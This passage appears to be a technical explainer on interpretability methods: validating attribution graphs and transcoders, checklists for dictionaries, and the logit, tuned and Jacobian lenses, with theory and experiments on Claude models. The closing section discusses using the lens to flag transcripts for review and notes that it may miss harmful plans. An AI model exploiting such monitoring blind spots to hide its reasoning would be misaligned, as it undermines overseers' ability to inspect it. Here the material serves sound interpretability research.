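### How well the graphs predict interventions

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change a group of features in the original model and see whether later features and the output change as expected. In most of their examples they set each feature to the negative of its original strength. They write the modified MLP outputs into a chosen range of layers and keep attention at its original values.

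Some of these tests are almost certain to succeed. A graph might show that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises an output score. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, suppressing A will then suppress B nearly automatically, because the intervention uses the same frozen map as the edge from A to B. Only the effects on C and the output are informative.

They also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and some groups of features needed stronger changes than others. In the graph for an acronym, suppressing one feature at the standard strength hardly affected the output, so they used five times that strength. Increasing the strength is reasonable if the feature represents only part of a mechanism, but the result then tests only the direction of the effect and not its size.

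Their broader measurements are more useful for judging an untested edge. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. The comparison ignored signs, so it doesn't show whether the graph correctly distinguishes excitation from suppression.

They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over several more layers, the directions gradually diverged and the sizes became badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. A path through neighbouring layers is therefore better supported than one that crosses most of the model. Attention was frozen in both models, so these figures don't include any error from changed attention.

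A transcoder can also reproduce the MLP outputs through different steps from those the model uses. In one graph made with separate transcoders for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the Copenhagen features into a single early layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it removes the mutual reinforcement, which may be part of the original model's computation.

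### Checks for dictionaries and graphs

1. **Measure the dictionary's error where you use it.** Report the unexplained variance and the number of active features on your own prompts, since an average over ordinary text can hide a failure. Then put the reconstruction into the model and measure the change in output. As a baseline, move the activation equally far along the difference between two real activations.
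2. **Find out what kind of error it is.** Fit a linear map from activations to errors, and test it on new data. If it predicts much of the error, try a wider dictionary. If it doesn't, keep the dictionary and solve for the codes on a sample of activations. A large improvement points to the encoder.
3. **Train a second dictionary from another random start.** Check whether it contains the directions that your conclusion depends on, and compare the overall similarity with that of random dictionaries.
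4. **Calculate the graph's error share.** The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that you can trace back to input tokens instead of error vectors. The completeness score gives credit for each explained step. If every node gets 80% of its input from explained sources, completeness is 0.8, but after two steps only 64% of the influence reaches back to the tokens. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, and 0.78 and 0.37 with separate ones. Both scores ignore the signs of edges. Look at the path you want to describe as well as the average, because in one disguised request for malware nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error vectors.
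5. **Perturb the original model.** Predict the sign and size of the effect before you run the test, and measure features at least two steps away from the change. Use several strengths, as in the amplitude sweep, and compare with equally strong features outside the proposed circuit. Run each test once with attention frozen and once with it free. If the results differ, the mechanism depends on attention changes that the graph can't show.
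6. **Compare similar prompts.** Build graphs for several prompts that should use the same mechanism, and for some that share their wording but should not. Compare groups of related features, not single ones. Ameisen and colleagues tried twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Fix the rule for grouping before you look at the new graphs, or you may be able to make any two of them agree.
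7. **Look for suppressed features.** Compare a prompt that produces the behaviour with a close variant that doesn't, and include features that are active on either one.

The dot product of one transcoder feature's output vectors with another's encoder vector gives a weight for their direct connection that is the same on every prompt. But Ameisen and colleagues found many large weights between features that were never active together in their data, so these weights may never affect the model. Multiplying each weight by how strongly the two features occur together removes many of these weights. It also hides real suppression, because if one feature reliably switches another off, the two will rarely be active together.

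## Replacing later layers with one averaged linear map

Unlike an attribution graph, which describes a single prompt, a lens uses the same fixed map for every prompt. You apply the map to an activation from a middle layer in place of all the later layers, then apply the model's own output step to get a ranked list of tokens. This takes one matrix multiplication per layer and needs no labelled concepts. But it assumes that a single map can replace the later layers on every input, and that assumption can fail completely in the XOR network.

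### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Let h be the residual stream at some layer and token position. A model's output step normalises the final residual vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this step directly to h:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

The logit lens requires no fitting. It assumes that a concept already has the direction it will have at the output, which is reasonable in the last few layers. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, is biased towards some tokens, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

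The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues, adds an affine map for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Ah + b))

According to *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), A starts as the identity, and training then adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's distribution over tokens and the model's final one.

Hernandez and colleagues (2023) took the map from the model's derivatives. Their linear relational embeddings cover one relation at a time, such as "plays the instrument", which takes a representation of Miles Davis to one of a trumpet. Let F be the model's map from subject to object, and Jᵢ its Jacobian at example subject sᵢ. Averaging the first-order approximations at n examples gives

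F(s) ≈ Ws + b, where W is the average of Jᵢ and b is the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied the same idea to the whole path from an activation to the output. If z is the final residual vector, their Jacobian lens is

J = the average of ∂z_t′/∂h_t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t
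Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jh))

To fit it:

1. Run a prompt and keep the residual stream at every layer.
2. Take one entry of the final residual vector, sum it over all positions, and backpropagate the sum to every layer.
3. Average the gradients over positions. This gives one row of J for each layer.
4. Repeat for the other entries, then average the matrices over prompts.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) uses the same sum over positions in its estimator. If all prompts have the same length, this sum differs from an average only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, but ten prompts were enough to beat the other two lenses on their tests. They usually stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

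| Method | Map | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h | No fitting |
| Tuned lens | Ah + b | Train it to match the model's next-token distribution |
| Linear relational embedding | Wh + b | Average the Jacobian over a handful of examples of one relation |
| Jacobian lens | Jh | Average the Jacobian over positions in a broad sample of text |

The Jacobian lens has no constant, although a first-order approximation needs one. The missing constant would add a fixed amount to each token's score before normalisation. Leaving it out can change which token ranks first for one activation, but matters less if you compare the same token's score across activations. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that averaging Jacobians up to the final residual vector also isn't the same as averaging the effects on the output scores, because the derivative of the final normalisation depends on the context.

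If you ignore the divisor in the final normalisation, each token's score is the dot product of h with a fixed vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives this vector as JᵀΓu, where u is the token's row of W_U and Γ contains the normalisation's learned scales. You can use these token vectors as probes or steering vectors.

### How averaging can erase an effect

In the XOR network, the derivative of y with respect to s is 1 at s = 0.8 and −1 at s = 1.5. If the sample contains both inputs equally often, the average derivative is zero. A lens built from this average would give the same reading for every s, although increasing s by 0.1 raises y by 0.1 at the first input and lowers it by 0.1 at the second. If the first input is three times as common as the second, the average is 0.5, which is wrong for both.

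An average of matrices can also have a different structure from any of them. Suppose one Jacobian multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and another multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 3. Both have singular values of 3 and 1, but their average multiplies both coordinates by 2, so it stretches every direction equally.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared single Jacobians with their mean in four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, one token ahead, on texts that included news, code, recipes and contracts. When they plotted the top 100 singular values of each matrix in two dimensions, the mean lay away from the individual Jacobians. The lens can still be useful, but you can't assume that the mean is typical of what the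 model does.

One remedy is to average over less varied inputs. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the results with learned weights. In the XOR network, separate averages for s = 0.8 and s = 1.5 would recover both slopes.

### Tests on Claude models

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, even though that word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

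To test whether the model used this, they swapped concepts in its activations. They wrote the part of the activation in the plane of two token vectors as a weighted sum of those vectors, swapped the two weights, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the answer matching the swapped-in concept ranked first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on each of the other two models.

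Swapping the intermediate concepts worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is good evidence that the model computes the animal before the number of legs, and that swapping the "spider" vector doesn't work only because it contains some of the vector for "8".

Swaps were less successful in a test that applied several functions to the same concept, such as a country's capital and its language. Of 192 swaps, 76 worked, rising to 101 at double strength. Failures were concentrated among concepts whose token vectors were only weakly present before the swap.

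Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of an activation the token vectors describe. They approximated activations by sums of up to about 25 token vectors with non-negative strengths, which never explained more than 10% of the variance. This small part still seems to matter a great deal for two-step questions. For each intermediate concept, the researchers made a difference-of-means vector and split it into a part built from token vectors, with roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the token-vector part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping only the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they also stopped it from changing the token-vector part in later layers.

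Token vectors are averaged gradients of the output, so you would expect them to affect it more than most directions do. Swapping an intermediate result that the model doesn't output provides stronger evidence, because the model then gives the answer that is correct for the replacement.

Which lens to use depends on whether you want the model's coming output or the steps before it. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, and the Jacobian lens ranked those concepts highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on four. The tuned lens did worst because it tends to show the output early instead of the intermediate steps. On a question that leads from Mars to "red", it showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". However,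 the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

Results on other models are mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports an independent replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the Jacobian lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The output step adds a constant to each token's score, and the same post found a correlation of 0.66 between a token's constant and the logarithm of its frequency. Common tokens can therefore rank highly for reasons unrelated to the activation. Subtracting these constants changed the ranks a lot, but the logit lens still scored better.

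### Which directions survive averaging

To explain what the average gives more weight to, Ostrow and colleagues treat the network as a dynamical system, with layers as time and token positions as space. They use the theory of Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast small disturbances grow or shrink in such a system.

Let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian from an activation in context c to the final residual vector τ tokens later. For a direction v of length 1, define

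a(v) = the average over c and τ of ‖K(c, τ)v‖
ρ_τ(v) = the average over c of ‖average over τ of K(c, τ)v‖, divided by a(v)
ρ_c(v) = ‖average over c and τ of K(c, τ)v‖, divided by the numerator of ρ_τ(v)

The magnitude a is the typical size of the effect. The lag coherence ρ_τ is 1 if the effect keeps the same direction at every later position, and falls towards 0 if effects at different positions cancel. The context coherence ρ_c does the same for different contexts. When you multiply the three, the denominators cancel, which leaves ‖Jv‖. The leading singular value of J is therefore

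σ₁ = the largest value of ρ_c(v) · ρ_τ(v) · a(v) over all directions v.

Each further singular value is the largest value of the same product among directions orthogonal to the earlier ones. Suppose the effects of v all lie along one output direction:

| Context | One token later | Two tokens later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The average size of the four effects is 2.5, so a = 2.5. The two context averages have a mean size of 2, so ρ_τ = 2/2.5 = 0.8. The overall average is 1, so ρ_c = 1/2. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 2.5 = 1, which is the effect that remains in J. In the XOR example, the magnitude is 1 but the context coherence is 0, so the effect that remains in J is 0.

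Each token vector is a mixture of these leading directions, weighted by the singular values and by how well each direction's effect matches the token's row of W_U.

The product formula holds for any set of matrices, but we need experiments to test whether you can predict which features of a trained model will have large products. Ostrow and colleagues built a task with three independent hidden variables, each occupying one of a few places on a ring. At each step, with probability λ, a variable moves a fixed number of places around the ring, plus some random jitter. Otherwise, it jumps to a random place. Only some tokens reveal the variables, so a good predictor has to remember them.

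The lens can be calculated exactly for the optimal predictor. If r is the average share of an observation's influence that survives one step, and θ is the angle the variable turns per step, the singular value is proportional to 1/|1 − re^(iθ)|. With r = 0.5, a variable that stays still gets three times the weight of one that moves to the opposite side at every step, because the moving variable's effects alternate in sign and partly cancel.

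They then trained two-layer transformers on the task and checked whether the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order:

| Property | How the three variables differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | λ of 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 | Predicted order in every training run |
| Lag coherence | Moves of 0, 2 or 4 places on a ring of 8 | Predicted order in every run at the first layer, and in all but one at the second |
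| Context coherence | The token showed the opposite state in 50%, 12.5% or 0% of cases | Predicted order, but noisier |

In the last test, the preceding token indicated whether the displayed state was reversed, so a model had to interpret the same token in opposite ways. The transformers' context coherence was much higher than the optimal predictor's for the variable reversed half of the time, and lower for the other variables. The theory predicted the order of the coherence values better than the values themselves. Ostrow and colleagues say their main limitation is that they used small models on an artificial task.

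Their definition counts effects only from the next token onward, whereas the original lens also includes the effect on the current position. That effect can be large, so the theory may describe the lens less well in late layers.

You can change which effects the lens emphasises by multiplying K(c, τ) by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. With ω = π, this reverses the sign at every second position, so effects that alternate in sign add up and constant ones cancel. Ostrow and colleagues suggest using such lenses to look for fast-changing information such as syntax, but they have tested this only on the toy task.

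### Why the explained variance doesn't follow

None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with an example that has two directions. A change along the first always has the same effect, while the effect of a change along the second reverses between tokens and between contexts, so averaging cancels it. If activations have a variance of 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second, the lens finds the first direction, which explains 1% of the variance. Swapping the two variances raises this to 99% without changing any Jacobian.

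The theory is therefore compatible with any share of variance, so the lens's small share in the Claude models isn't evidence for it. A small share also doesn't show that a direction is unimportant to the model.

### Is the lens a least-squares fit?

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the lens as the best linear predictor of the model's later final-layer vectors. If y is the average of those vectors, the least-squares slope is

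W* = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹.

By Stein's lemma, W* equals the average Jacobian if y is a function of h and h is normally distributed. For example, if s in the XOR network is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both −0.16.

Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from normally distributed. They have heavy tails, and a few entries are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Without normality, the average derivative can differ from the slope of the best-fitting line. For example, if s is only ever 0.8 or 1.5, the average derivative is 0, but the line through the two outputs has a slope of −0.43.

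Yan and colleagues include an error term for non-normal activations. They report that this error and the error from curvature both shrink towards the output in Qwen3-8B, and that the measured total error agrees with their theory. But their formula for the total adds a squared prediction error to the squared size of a difference between matrices. These are different quantities, so the agreement is hard to interpret.

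Even if activations were normally distributed, the regression slope could differ from the average Jacobian, because y also depends on other tokens. Suppose y equals another token's activation, which has the same variance as h and a correlation of 0.8 with it. The least-squares slope on h is 0.8, but the derivative with respect to h is 0, because it is taken with the other token held fixed. This may partly explain why the tuned lens predicts outputs better and the Jacobian lens is more useful for interventions.

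Yan and colleagues also found, independently of this argument, that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobian's total squared size. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a close neighbour, and others involve a few positions that affect, or depend on, many others. Keeping only the largest 20% of pairs raised the average number of places where the lens showed an intermediate concept from 18.7 to 22.1, but keeping only 1% lowered it to 16.5. Yan and colleagues call the work unfinished. The score doesn't fall when the lens shows a concept where it doesn't belong. The filtered matrix is also no longer the average in Stein's lemma, so the improvement gives the least-squares interpretation little support.

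### Checking a lens

1. **Compare single inputs with the mean.** For the token you care about, one backward pass gives its vector in a single context. Compute this for a few dozen contexts and take the cosine of each with the averaged vector. If the cosines have both signs, effects are cancelling, and you should look at groups of contexts separately.
2. **Measure agreement across contexts.** Compute ρ_c for the direction, and compare it with what chance would give. The average of n unrelated vectors of equal length has about 1/√n of their length, so unrelated effects give a ρ_c of about 0.32 with ten contexts and 0.03 with 1,000. Fitting the lens on two separate halves of the text also shows whether the token vector is stable.
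3. **Run the logit lens too.** It costs almost nothing. If it shows the same concept, your result doesn't depend on the averaging. Check as well that the token doesn't rank highly on unrelated text.
4. **Test the readout by intervention.** Swap the concept for another and predict the new answer before you run the test. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares its target direction in Minerva-7B with a random direction, an unrelated token and the true token. The target produced 11 corrected answers and the controls produced none, although the true token's direction changed the output just as much. The paper also warns that its automatic scoring of this step was unreliable, so read the answers yourself.
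5. **Copy the whole activation from a matching prompt.** As with the trained directions described earlier, a swap that has a larger effect than the whole activation may not show how the model normally works.

A concept's appearance in the readout doesn't show that the model uses it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and found "Spanish" in the readouts whatever they asked the model to do. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

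### When the lens shows nothing

A concept's absence from the readout is even weaker evidence. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines and broke them at about the right column, which requires some record of the line's length, but no number appeared in the readouts. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length directly, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered correctly. The model had the information in both cases, but in the first it used it in a form that the lens didn't show.

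In theory, the lens may also miss a feature whose effects reverse between contexts, change quickly from token to token, or are small for tiny changes and large for bigger ones, as on a plateau. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so a concept like "prompt injection" appears as two separate words at best, and some concepts may have no clear match. In roughly the first third of the Claude models' layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the averaged map is too inaccurate so far from the output.

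For these reasons, they recommend using the lens to flag transcripts for closer review, but don't claim it would reveal every harmful plan. If you suspect that a model represents something the lens doesn't show, you can train a probe for it, or patch the activation between two prompts that differ only in that respect.
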